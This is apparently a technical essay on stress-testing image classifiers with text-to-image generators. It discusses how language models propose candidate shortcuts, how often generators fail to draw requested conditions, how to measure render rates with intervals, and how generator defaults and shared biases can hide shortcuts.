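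*Searching for What Matters* (2026) comes closer to the tester's position, although it uses tables of data. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 351 plausible causes for outcomes such as a missed payment or a return to hospital, and built them into 15 synthetic tables with up to 10 million rows. They then gave their search program, HypAgent, a table and the name of the outcome, and it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help find the causes.

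In each round, the language model suggests six directions. HypAgent checks each on a sample of 1,000 rows, studies the most promising one in the full table, and subtracts what it has explained before starting again. It missed 172 of the 351 planted causes, or 49 per cent:

| Reason for the miss | Number |
|---|---|
| Found a relevant variable but described its effect wrongly | 87 |
| Missed the relevant variables | 53 |
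| Got the size of the effect wrong | 32 |

The last row hardly matters for a stress test, because a tester who learns that watermarks affect a classifier has made the discovery even if the estimated effect is a bit off. HypAgent at least reached a relevant variable in 298 of 351 cases, or 85 per cent.

Some of the 87 errors of description would matter more. Suppose a watermark raises a classifier's score on daytime photographs and lowers it by the same amount on nighttime ones. A tester who proposes watermarks but averages over day and night together will see no effect and rule them out. About a fifth of the planted causes reversed direction in this way, depending on another variable.

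The 85 per cent figure is also probably too high for images. Every table came with between 53 and 65 named columns, so the language model chose from a list that somebody else had written, whereas a photograph comes with no such list. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of columns from 50 to only 100 lowered HypAgent's overall score (which combines the share of planted causes it found with the share of its claims that were correct) from 0.61 to 0.45.

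Another problem is that one Claude model generated the causes and another searched for them. The planted causes were therefore the kind a Claude model would generate. The researchers leave tests with other model families to future work.

HypAgent found 51 per cent of the causes, while a language model that could look at 1,000 rows but couldn't run any analysis found 33 per cent. Like the teddy bear example from Li and colleagues, this suggests that a proposer will do better if it gets results back than if it writes its whole list in advance.

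### Asking several models

Asking several language models for attributes can fill gaps in an incomplete list if the models miss different things. But they learn from much the same text, and people write far more about dogs on beaches than about metal tokens in the corners of X-rays. A feature that hardly anyone mentions could be missing from every model's list.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people often write about 80 per cent of the shortcuts, and that a model proposes each of these with probability 0.9. The other 20 per cent rarely appear in text, and a model proposes each of them with probability 0.05. The share that at least one of k models proposes is then

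0.8 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

One model proposes 73 per cent of the shortcuts. The middle column shows what would happen if each model had a 73 per cent chance of proposing each shortcut, independently of the other models.

| Number of models | All shortcuts equally easy | One in five rarely written about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 93% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 88% |

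By the fifth model in the right-hand column, almost no new proposals appear, and a tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the list is complete. Estimating the number of unseen proposals from how often the models repeat each other would lead to the same mistake.

The most direct evidence on images comes from *SpurLens* (2025), which uses GPT-4 to suggest objects that might mislead a model about what a picture contains. The researchers worried that relying on one language model would bias the results, so they gave others the same task. Those models' suggestions overlapped heavily with GPT-4's, which reassured the researchers. The overlap does suggest that the choice of model makes little difference, but we would also expect it if all the models had the same gaps. Comparing their lists can't reveal a feature missing from all of them.

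The overlap may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers matched each new suggestion with the most similar one on GPT-4's list, and two lists of things found near the same object will contain similar items anyway. A much larger study has drawn a similar objection. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to 25 language models and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. They warn that combining models may add little real variety. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, with a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 by their measurements.

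Some of the effect remains after this correction. Pairs in the original study exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. Neither team compared the models with people, so it is unclear whether a group of human testers would produce more varied lists.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the responses compared it to a river. The responses still included 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. Asking for 50 possible shortcuts should therefore bring up more unusual ideas than asking 50 times for the most likely one.

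Studies of wrong answers also suggest that models share gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. But multiple-choice tests can exaggerate this agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came mostly from one small model's tendency to pick certain answer letters.

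Forecasts don't have the problem that letters do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. When forecasts are averaged, three equally good models with that correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Forecasting an event is also a different task from listing possible causes.

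Some evidence suggests that combining models helps. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports that groups of different models scored significantly higher on a test of scientific creativity than their individual members. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared how many varied answers 18 open models gave and found that no model was best for every question. For the simple questions, no model was ever more than 5 per cent ahead of all the others. That could mean that the models have different strengths or that they give much the same answers.

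Asking a second language model takes little effort and is worthwhile, but the tester shouldn't treat it as an independent check. None of these studies directly measures how often language models miss the same shortcuts. That would require a set of real shortcuts found without a language model's help. Until then, it is probably better to give the models different material, such as captions for one and a batch of training images for another. For the X-rays, a third language model would probably add less than a radiographer, who handles the metal tokens every day.

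## Checking that the generator can draw each condition

The generator still has to draw each attribute on the list. Image quality doesn't show whether it has, because an X-ray that should contain a metal token can look good without one.

### Objects that vanish

Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied this problem in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019). They tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), a leading type of image generator before diffusion models. They ran 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones through a network that labels every pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the totals. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN, the best of the three GANs they tried on bedrooms, drew about the right amount of bed and curtain but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

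These GANs took no prompts, so the totals mix objects that a generator can't draw with objects that it can draw but seldom does. To separate the two, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest match the generator could produce. They searched only its later layers, which can produce everything the complete generator can and more, so the complete generator can't draw anything that those layers can't. In the reconstructions, large human figures and fences were absent rather than blurred or misshapen, and the rest of the scene looked as if they had never been there.

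### Why asking isn't enough

Current generators take prompts, so a tester can ask for the fence, but whether it appears depends partly on the training data. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) describes a collection of 31 million captioned images in which "man" occurs 1.8 million times, "submarine" 332 times and "greenfinch" 24 times. A generator trained on this collection was more likely to succeed at combining two concepts when they were common.

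The researchers then took a generator that had never seen certain concepts and trained it on pictures of two of them, with no picture showing both. They asked for the two together in 25 different captions. A picture counted as a success if a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) confirmed both objects and the relationship between them. The brackets give the number of training images for the commoner and the rarer concept:

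| Training set | Piano and submarine | Volcano and twins |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 16% (3,000 and 30) | 28% (1,000 and 100) |
| Unbalanced, five times larger | 20% (15,000 and 150) | 20% (5,000 and 500) |
| Balanced | 56% (150 and 150) | 64% (500 and 500) |

The larger unbalanced set contains every image in the balanced one. Removing almost 15,000 pictures of the more common concept nearly tripled the success rate, so the rarer concept's share of the data seems to matter more than the number of examples. The samples are small (16 per cent is 4 pictures out of 25), but the gap between the balanced and unbalanced sets is large for both pairs.

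A familiar object can also override an unusual attribute. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RADIANCE*, call this "prior dominance". In their example, a generator asked for a thorny dolphin may be able to draw dolphins and thorns separately, but it has learned so strongly what a dolphin looks like that it leaves out the thorns. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, similarly explain why a request for a yawning orange tends to produce an ordinary orange.

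A generator given a prompt for a dolphin with thorns may draw an ordinary dolphin, or a spiky creature that is no longer a dolphin. A request for a butterfly-shaped bowl can produce a normal bowl with a butterfly beside it. In a stress test, the ordinary dolphin can hide a weakness, like the cow picture with no beach, and the spiky creature can cause a false alarm, like the beach with no cow. The bowl error is harder to spot because a careless check will find both a bowl and a butterfly.

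In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that when a generator fails to draw a rare prompt, the prompt's meaning is already present in the vectors that represent the text, but the generator fails to use it. For example, a generator that can easily draw a child riding a swing fails to draw a carrot riding one. When they spread those vectors further apart inside the network, without any retraining, attributes such as a golden retriever's tiger stripes appeared more clearly. If they are right, a generator that fails to draw a condition may still be able to draw it with a different prompt or different settings.

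### How often generators fail

The largest map of such failures comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*. They combined 758 objects with 437 attributes, used a language model to remove pairs that make no sense, and generated 25 images for each prompt. A vision-language model chose the best description of each image from several alternatives. If fewer than 80 per cent of its answers matched the prompt, the combination counted as a failure. The table gives the results for two versions of Stable Diffusion:

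| Prompt | Failures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Failures, SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| Object with one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| Object with two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |

The last row looks better than the second only because the search skipped any combination that extended a failed one. This also explains why SDXL Turbo has more failures in total (439,942 against 247,430). More of its simple prompts succeeded, so the search tried more complicated ones.

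These numbers probably understate somewhat how well the generators draw. A clock that has the right colours in 57 per cent of images counts as a failure, although a tester could still work with it. The automatic judge's labels also differed from people's on roughly one attribute in six or seven, so some well-drawn combinations could have fallen below the threshold. Even if half of the failures in the second row were wrongly counted, a tester using either generator should expect trouble drawing many of the conditions on a list.

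A tester can't easily guess which conditions a generator will fail to draw. Chen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 often draws a red tomato when asked for a pink one, although it can draw a purple one. FLUX.1-dev often fails to draw a grey camera but consistently draws cameras in other colours. Concepts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly tended to be scarce in its training data, yet it also failed on "badminton" and "sensor", which were relatively common. So a tester can't rely on word counts to predict failures, even for a generator whose training data is public.

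Newer generators do better overall on RareBench, a set of prompts that give objects unlikely attributes. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, report these scores, which come from GPT-4o:

| Generator | Average of all categories | Unusual properties | Unusual textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.9 | 55.0 | 33.8 |
| SDXL | 52.0 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 53.1 |
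| FLUX | 57.9 | 58.1 | 47.5 |

Newer generators score lower on some conditions, which the averages hide. Stable Diffusion 3 scores lower than version 1.5 on unusual properties and lower than SDXL on textures, so a tester who upgrades the generator should measure every condition again. Metzen and colleagues found something similar when they deliberately built errors into a classifier. Stable Diffusion 1.5 exposed those errors much better than two later versions did, which they attributed to its images following the prompt more faithfully.

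The newest generators seem to have much less trouble with ordinary prompts. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated from 1 to 10 how well images matched general prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 5.48, its successor GPT Image 2 8.96, and Google's Nano Banana Pro 8.65.

Unusual requests remain difficult. *GenOlympiad* (2026), which uses prompts at the limit of what generators can do, compares newer systems including GPT-Image-2.5, Seedream 5.0 Pro and FLUX.2 pro. Nano Banana Pro did best and also led on instructions that contradict how the world normally looks, but it scored only 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) warns its automatic judge, in the scoring instructions, that all models often draw the normal object instead of the one requested. The warning isn't a measurement, but it suggests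 the failure was still common enough to need one. These results don't show whether GPT-Image-2.5 can draw a pink tomato, but a tester can find out in a few minutes.

### Measuring the render rate

For each condition, the tester generates a batch of images with the same prompt, generator version and settings as in the real test, and keeps all of them. People who haven't seen the tested model's answers then record whether each image shows the object, whether the object has the attribute, and whether anything else looks odd. Only images that show the object with the attribute count towards the render rate.

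A rate from a small batch means little without an interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Metzen and colleagues used in a related check, suits yes/no counts like this one. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the render rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the upper end is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have the same chance.

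| Images that show the condition | Render rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0% | 0 to 21% |
| 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 2 to 38% |
| 14 of 100 | 14% | 8 to 22% |
| 28 of 200 | 14% | 10 to 20% |

Sixteen images per subgroup, the number Metzen and colleagues used, are enough to show that the generator has trouble with a condition but too few to measure how much. The same caution applies to the map of failures. Chen and colleagues defend their batches of 25 by showing that further images barely changed the average success rate, but any running average changes less as a batch grows. With 20 successes out of 25, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 93 per cent.

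Labelling 100 images for each of the 1,230 minivan subgroups would mean 123,000 judgements, or about 100 hours at three seconds per image. A model could reasonably do a first pass, but its scores may be too high. On RareBench, Kang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3 scored 49.4 for unusual properties when GPT-4o marked the images and 33.3 when people did. If other automatic judges also score unusual attributes too highly, they will be least reliable for the conditions that most need checking. A tester with little time could have people label 20 images for every condition, then label more wherever the first batch looks poor.

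Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to check how well their images matched the prompts. For 100 kinds of car, such as a red van in a city, an average of 89 per cent of the images matched, and no kind fell below 85 per cent. This is good evidence that the generator can draw ordinary cars, but weaker evidence that it can draw a purple minivan in front of a "lightning house". The check is also not fully independent, because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder.

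### What a low render rate does to the result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watermark lowers the tested model's accuracy from 90 to 40 per cent, and that the generator draws the watermark in 14 per cent of the images whose prompts include it, slightly below the success rate for the piano and submarine. A batch of 16 such images would contain about 2.2 watermarked images on average (16 × 0.14). The chance of getting none is 0.86¹⁶, or about 9 per cent.

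If the other images behave like ordinary ones, the average drop in accuracy is

measured drop = render rate × true drop = 0.14 × 50 = 7 points

In a batch of 16, each image is worth 6.25 points, so a catastrophic shortcut looks like roughly one extra mistake. Ordinary luck moves the accuracy of such a batch by about as much. To detect a fall from 90 to 83 per cent reliably, a tester would need around 370 images with the watermark prompt and as many without it. If every image showed the watermark, about 10 of each would do. (Both figures assume a conventional 5 per cent significance test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop.)

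Dividing the measured drop by the render rate recovers the 50 points on average, but it also multiplies the random error by seven. A better method is to use the labels from the earlier check to calculate accuracy only for the images that show the watermark. If there are few of them, the tester at least knows that the condition needs more images.

Metzen and colleagues use the median to guard against a few faulty images, but it is less sensitive than the mean when the generator rarely draws the requested condition. If the model's confidence is 0.95 without a watermark and 0.45 with one, two watermarked images out of 16 lower the mean to 0.89 but leave the median at 0.95. The median changes only when at least half of the images show the condition.

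| Render rate | Expected images out of 16 | Average size of a 50-point drop | Chance that the median moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.2 | 7 points | less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 4.8 | 15 points | 7% |
| 50% | 8 | 25 points | 60% |
| 89% | 14.2 | 44.5 points | almost 100% |

The median is a sensible choice at the 89 per cent that Metzen and colleagues measured for ordinary cars. If the generator seldom draws a condition correctly, the median will almost certainly miss the failure. Generating more images makes a miss more likely, because a larger batch is less likely to contain a majority of watermarked images by chance. A tester who wants protection from faulty images can report the mean and the lowest few scores alongside the median, and look at the images behind those low scores.

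### When the validator removes the hard cases

The obvious answer to a low render rate is a validator that discards images without the attribute. This helps, but it works less well the rarer the condition is. Suppose a validator accepts 90 per cent of the images that show the condition and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of those that don't. With a render rate of r, the share of accepted images that really show the condition is

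0.9r / (0.9r + 0.05(1 − r))

| Render rate | Accepted out of 1,000 images | Accepted images that show the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 815 | 99% |
| 14% | 169 | 75% |
| 2% | 67 | 27% |

The same validator is almost perfect for a common condition, but most of the images it accepts for a very rare one are wrong. It may also be worse at recognising rare attributes than common ones, which would further reduce both the number of accepted images and the share that is correct.

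If the tester generates a fixed number of images, these rejections can remove a condition altogether. From a batch of 16, about two images would survive at a render rate of 14 per cent, and probably none at 2 per cent. A tester who requires at least eight images per condition would drop both conditions. The final results would then list only conditions that the generator draws well, and a reader could not tell from them that others had been on the list.

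Le Coz and colleagues avoided this by generating images for each condition until they had 50 accepted ones, however many attempts it took. Their filter used CLIP to compare each image with the prompts for all 1,032 conditions, and accepted it only if its own prompt was the best match. But they don't say which conditions needed hundreds of attempts. A condition that needed 60 attempts and one that needed 600 both appear as 50 valid images, although the second set may be a very odd selection.

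For every condition, testers should therefore publish how many images they generated, how many the validator rejected and how many of the accepted images people confirmed. If the validator rejected 550 images of blue dogs at night and 10 of brown dogs by day, readers will know to trust the result for blue dogs at night less. Testers should report a condition as "not tested" when it has too few usable images.

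Counting rejected images won't reveal every problem. When Le Coz and colleagues asked for a front view of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night, nearly all of the images were cartoons. When they changed only "raining" to "snowing", this tendency disappeared. As with the umbrellas, a tester could blame the rain for an effect of the drawing style.

The filter can't be expected to catch cartoons, because none of its 1,032 prompts mentions style. A cartoon of a green dog in night rain still fits its own prompt better than the prompt for a brown dog at the beach. Each part of the condition may also be present, so a simple count would give a high render rate. The people who label the images therefore need room to record anything else that looks odd. Testers also can't save work by checking "green", "night" and "rain" separately, because the cartoon style appeared only when they were combined.

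### Getting the generator to draw it

Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to make the generator draw a condition. Le Coz and colleagues suggest adding "a realistic image" to the green dog's prompt. Metzen and colleagues gave the word "minivan" one and a half times its normal weight, which made minivans appear more reliably, though higher weights damaged the images. Rewriting the whole prompt with a language model also helps with some tasks. In *GenOlympiad*, this considerably improved the text inside GPT-Image-2.5's pictures but improved spatial arrangements only a little.

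Other methods change how the generator works. One, R2F, uses GPT-4o to produce a more common prompt related to the rare one, such as "a hairy animal" for "a hairy frog". The generator alternates between the two prompts for the first part of the denoising and finishes with the rare one. This raised the RareBench average for Stable Diffusion 3 from 61.5 to 75.7. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's output on when to switch varied between runs, so they based the timing on the generator's own attention weights. This and some other changes raised the score to 83.1.

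Jiang and colleagues object that the common prompt brings unwanted features with it. A bearded apple that starts out as a bearded person may get its beard but lose the shape of an apple. They run the generator with the rare prompt and with the plain one, such as "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus", and add the difference to each denoising step:

ε = ε(standard) + s × (ε(rare) − ε(plain))

Each ε is a prediction of the noise to remove, and s sets how strongly to emphasise the difference, which should correspond to the hair. An outline taken from an ordinary octopus keeps the shape intact. Instead of a second prompt, Ni and colleagues give the generator one reference image of the object and one of the attribute. After every step, they check which of the two the emerging picture is losing and adjust the picture to restore it.

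A distorted apple would cause a false alarm in a stress test, so after applying any of these methods, the tester should measure the render rate again and check that the generator has drawn both the object and the attribute correctly. The last three methods also need access to the generator's internal calculations, which most commercial systems don't provide.

These methods differ in what else they require. R2F needs a more familiar thing that has the same attribute. Ni and colleagues' method needs a generator that can draw the attribute by itself, because the generator normally makes the reference images. Jiang and colleagues' method needs the plain version of the prompt, which is easy to write for a hairy octopus, and Kang and colleagues' method needs only the original prompt. But all of these methods start from a prompt that names the rare attribute, so none of them can help with a metal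 token that nobody has thought of.

Training the generator further on real examples can work when no prompt does. In the piano and submarine experiment, 150 pictures of each were enough for a success rate of 56 per cent. It is harder to improve a generator's handling of rare concepts in general. The same study tested this with Inert-CompBench, a set of about 1,000 prompts that pair a common concept with one at least 100 times rarer. The original generator succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Training from scratch with a method that gives rare concepts more weight raised this to 57 per cent, but using the method only for a final round of training raised it to just 46 per cent.

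To fine-tune a generator to draw the metal token, a tester would need to know that the token is what it should learn, and would need scans that contain one. If all the scans come from a single hospital, the generator may also learn that hospital's contrast and framing. The tester could instead copy the token from one of the scans and paste it into X-rays from elsewhere, without using a generator.

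## Finding out what the generator draws when nothing is specified

An image generator has to fill in attributes that the prompt leaves out. If a tester asks for "a doctor" without mentioning age, the doctor in the picture will still look a certain age. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) warns that the prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and that "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, tiered, white one. The default distribution is how often the generator produces each value of an attribute that the prompt doesn't mention.

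An unlisted shortcut can get into the test images only through these defaults. Suppose nobody has thought of the metal token. If half of the generated X-rays happen to contain one, a tester who looks through the misdiagnosed X-rays may notice that tokens keep turning up. If none contain a token, the results will look the same whether or not the tested model relies on tokens.

Longer prompts don't solve this. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which studies how generators fill in unspecified attributes, used a language model to write prompts of up to 40 words and list the attributes each prompt left open. The language model's instructions suggested attributes such as gender, hair colour, viewpoint and time of day. A photograph has many more, and even a list of omitted attributes is unlikely to include a metal token.

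### A hundred kinds of car

Metzen and colleagues measured how uneven the defaults can be. They combined five colours, five backgrounds and four body types into 100 subgroups of car, then generated two sets of 40,000 images. The prompts for the first set named every subgroup equally often, while the second set used only the prompt "An image of a car." They then used CLIP to estimate each subgroup's share of the images, which would be 0.01 if the subgroups were evenly represented.

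When the prompts named the subgroups, the 95 per cent interval for each subgroup's share of images had a lower end above 0.005. With the plain prompt, the upper end for the rarest subgroup was below 0.0001, or 1 image in 10,000. That subgroup may not have appeared at all, since the interval for 0 images out of 40,000 ends at about 0.00009, and a single image would raise that to 0.00014.

The minivan test used 1,230 prompts with 16 images each, or 19,680 images. If an unlisted condition appears at a rate of 0.0001, the expected number of examples is

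19,680 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.97

So the whole test would contain fewer than two examples on average, with a 14 per cent chance of containing none. Two examples would almost certainly fall in different batches, each with 15 ordinary images, and neither batch's median would move. Even if the classifier got both wrong, the tester would see two unexplained errors among almost 20,000 images. Collecting 100 examples would take about a million images.

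This is close to a worst case because it uses the rarest of 100 combinations of three values. Many single attributes that a tester forgets, such as a person in the background, will be far more common, but some will be rarer, and the tester can't tell which from the prompt.

### What a generator draws by default and what it can draw

A low default share doesn't mean that the generator can't draw something. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured the two separately for 30 everyday objects. A language model wrote plain prompts, such as "The dog plays in the grass", and matching prompts with one attribute added, such as "The brown dog plays in the grass". A vision-language model then scored every image for every attribute. The final score for an attribute a is

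S(a) = average score for a − average score for the other attributes of the same type

In an invented example, if pictures of tables averaged 0.9 for "wooden" and 0.1 for the other materials, "wooden" would score 0.8. A score near zero on plain prompts means the attribute is about as common as its alternatives, while a high score on prompts that name the attribute means the generator can draw it.

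All four generators mostly drew passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds by default. Some could draw a military aeroplane, a glass table or a flying bird on request. In such cases, a tester who notices the gap can add the attribute to the list.

Other defaults are harder to change. All four generators tended to draw pillows even when asked for a bed without them. If a classifier recognises beds partly by their pillows, a tester could add "without pillows" to the prompt, still get beds with pillows, and miss the problem. Conversely, one generator drew full refrigerators when the prompt didn't mention their contents, but struggled to draw them on request.

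Guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, also involves a trade-off. When Teotia and colleagues raised it from 2 to 7.5 on one generator, the average score for requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315, while the score for default diversity, which would be 1 if all attributes were equally common, fell from 0.839 to 0.802. The changes are modest, but a tester who raises guidance to get more purple minivans will probably get less variety in everything the prompt leaves out. Larger generators also tended to have less default diversity, but they differed in design and training data too, so size may not be the reason.

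### Attributes that appear together

A default can also change with the rest of the prompt. In the images Le Coz and colleagues generated, for example, the model added sunglasses to beach scenes and umbrellas to rainy ones.

Editing an existing photograph reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed their apparent race, and adding "stylish" sometimes added makeup.

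Prabhu and colleagues looked through all 781 edited images for similar problems and removed another 8. Such a review can catch changes that people recognise as stereotypes, but a reviewer looking for ethical problems has no reason to flag an umbrella, because it isn't offensive.

Once someone has noticed the umbrella, labelling the images can separate its effect from that of the rain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the rainy pictures contain an umbrella, that an umbrella lowers the classifier's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, and that rain itself has no effect. Accuracy on the rainy pictures will be

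0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66 per cent

The test appears to show that rain lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points. If the tester splits the rainy pictures by umbrella, accuracy is 60 per cent with an umbrella and 90 per cent without, which correctly suggests that umbrellas cause the drop. But only one rainy picture in five lacks an umbrella, so the batch has to be fairly large. If every rainy picture had an umbrella, the split would be impossible. The tester could then ask for umbrellas in sunshine, which are probably easier to get than rain without umbrellas, given what happened with the pillows.

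### Correlations that the generator shares with the tested model

The hardest case is a generator that has learned the same correlation as the model being tested. Suppose a classifier and a generator both learn from X-rays in which a metal token usually accompanies pneumonia. The generator will then usually draw a token when asked for pneumonia and leave it out when asked for healthy lungs. A classifier that looks only at the token will get nearly all of these images right.

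The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. It assumes that half of the scans show the disease and that the classifier uses only the token.

| Test scans | Diseased scans with a token | Healthy scans with a token | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans set aside from the training data | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Generated, same skew as the training data | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Generated, stronger skew | 99% | 1% | 99% |
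| Generated, tokens equally common in both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the generator reproduces the skew, the synthetic test is no better than ordinary testing on held-out data. If it amplifies the skew, the classifier looks even better than it does on real scans. The test exposes the shortcut clearly only when tokens are equally common in both groups, which a tester is unlikely to arrange without already suspecting the tokens.

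A generator and a classifier can both learn to associate cows with grass even if they were trained on different photographs, because photographs of cows usually show grass, whoever collects them.

Teotia and colleagues provide some evidence that defaults follow the training data. They trained a generator on a collection of 12 million captioned images, compared the attributes in its default pictures with those in the collection, and found a correlation of 0.85. Ceramic bowls, for example, were common in both and wooden ones rare in both. The same vision-language model scored both sets, so its mistakes may explain part of the agreement. There were also exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but rare in the default pictures. Collecting more photographs of a neglected attribute may therefore not be enough to make it appear.

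This is only indirect evidence for a shared blind spot, because Teotia and colleagues compared a generator with its training images and didn't test a classifier. Metzen and colleagues write that if a generator can't produce images of a marginalised group, their method can't reveal that a classifier performs badly on that group, but they don't measure how often this happens. A direct test would be to train a generator and a classifier on the same skewed X-rays, run the stress test, and repeat it with a generator trained on balanced scans. Shared blind spots seem very likely, given how both models learn, but without results of that kind nobody can say how many shortcuts they hide.

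The overlap is at least incomplete. Stable Diffusion could draw the small orange minivan that ViT-B/16 often mistook for a snowplow, even though such minivans are presumably rare in photographs. But the prompt asked for that combination, so the result is weak evidence about shortcuts that nobody names.

### Reproducing a skew and amplifying it

A generator can hide a shortcut just by reproducing the skew in its training data, but exaggerating that skew makes the shortcut harder to find. With the 95 per cent skew in the table, 50 of 1,000 generated X-rays would break the pattern. The classifier would get all 50 wrong, and a tester who studied those errors might well spot the token. With a 99 per cent skew, the tester would have only 10 errors to study.

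Researchers disagree about how much generators amplify the biases in their training data. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of Stable Diffusion. One found that its images sometimes showed stronger biases than its training data. The other attributed most of the difference to a mismatch between training captions and prompts. For example, if captions tended to say "female doctor" for women and just "doctor" for men, the prompt "doctor" would mostly match photographs of men, and the generator could look more biased than its training data as a whole.

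To rule out such effects, Zhang and colleagues trained generators that take no prompt at all. They used one collection of more than 200,000 celebrity faces and another of fashion photographs. A classifier labelled 10,000 generated images and a set of real images that the generator hadn't seen, and for each attribute they calculated

shift = |share of generated images − share of real images|

The table gives the lowest average shifts for their large diffusion model, in percentage points:

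| Type of attribute | Faces | Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear-cut, such as eyeglasses or denim | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| A matter of degree, such as smiling or a loose fit | 3.25 | 4.73 |

These shifts are small, so the generators mostly reproduced the skews in their data. A smaller diffusion model and a GAN called BigGAN shifted more.

Much of the difference between the rows seems to come from the labelling classifier. It gives each face a score for "smiling" and calls everything above a threshold a smile. Many faces lie close to that threshold, so a slight change in the pictures moves a lot of them across it. Few faces are on the borderline between wearing glasses and not wearing them. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and all of them rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. With the threshold in the middle of the curve, the measured share rises by 4 points. With the threshold two standard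 deviations above the middle, it rises by only 0.6. The pictures have changed equally in both cases. (Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by how many images lay near the threshold, so some of the pattern follows from the sorting.)

This is good evidence against assuming that every generator greatly exaggerates its data, but it is less reassuring about rare attributes. An attribute present in 0.5 per cent of the training photographs could vanish and produce a shift of only 0.5 percentage points, which is below the average shift for clear-cut attributes. The study also measured each attribute separately. Two attributes could keep their overall shares but appear together much more often than in the training photographs, and a shortcut depends on which attributes appear together.

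Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to generators without prompts and to these two collections. They left out guidance because it reduces variety, and they suspect it also affects bias. The guidance experiment by Teotia and colleagues is consistent with that suspicion. A tester who uses a text-to-image generator with strong guidance therefore shouldn't assume its shifts are equally small.

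### Auditing the defaults

The simplest audit is to generate a few hundred images with the plain prompt, and more with some of the prompts from the real test, and have people write down whatever recurs. This should reveal the umbrellas quickly. It is much less informative about things that never appear, because people rarely notice what is missing and a count of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If none of 200 images contains a token, the 95 per cent interval for its rate still extends to 1.8 per cent, or to 0.4 per cent with 1,000 images.

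OpenBias, which D'Incà and colleagues published in 2024, automates the audit. As *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, a language model reads captions and proposes possible biases for each one, along with the values each bias could take and a question to ask about the picture. The generator then draws several images per caption from different starting noise, and a vision-language model answers the question for each image. If one answer dominates, the generator has a strong default for that attribute.

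A language model now names the attributes instead of the tester, so the audit can have the same gaps as a machine-written attribute list. *MineTheGap* (2025) reports that for the caption "A person wears purple and black striped socks," OpenBias proposed checking only whether the socks were purple or black, although the caption had already specified both. It proposed nothing about the person. For another caption, the vision-language model couldn't reliably judge a child's age or race, so OpenBias missed the bias at the measuring stage. Across 200 prompts that *MineTheGap* had picked out as biased, OpenBias proposed only 19 different kinds of bias. These examples come from a paper on a competing method and illustrate failures, so they don't show how often OpenBias fails in general.

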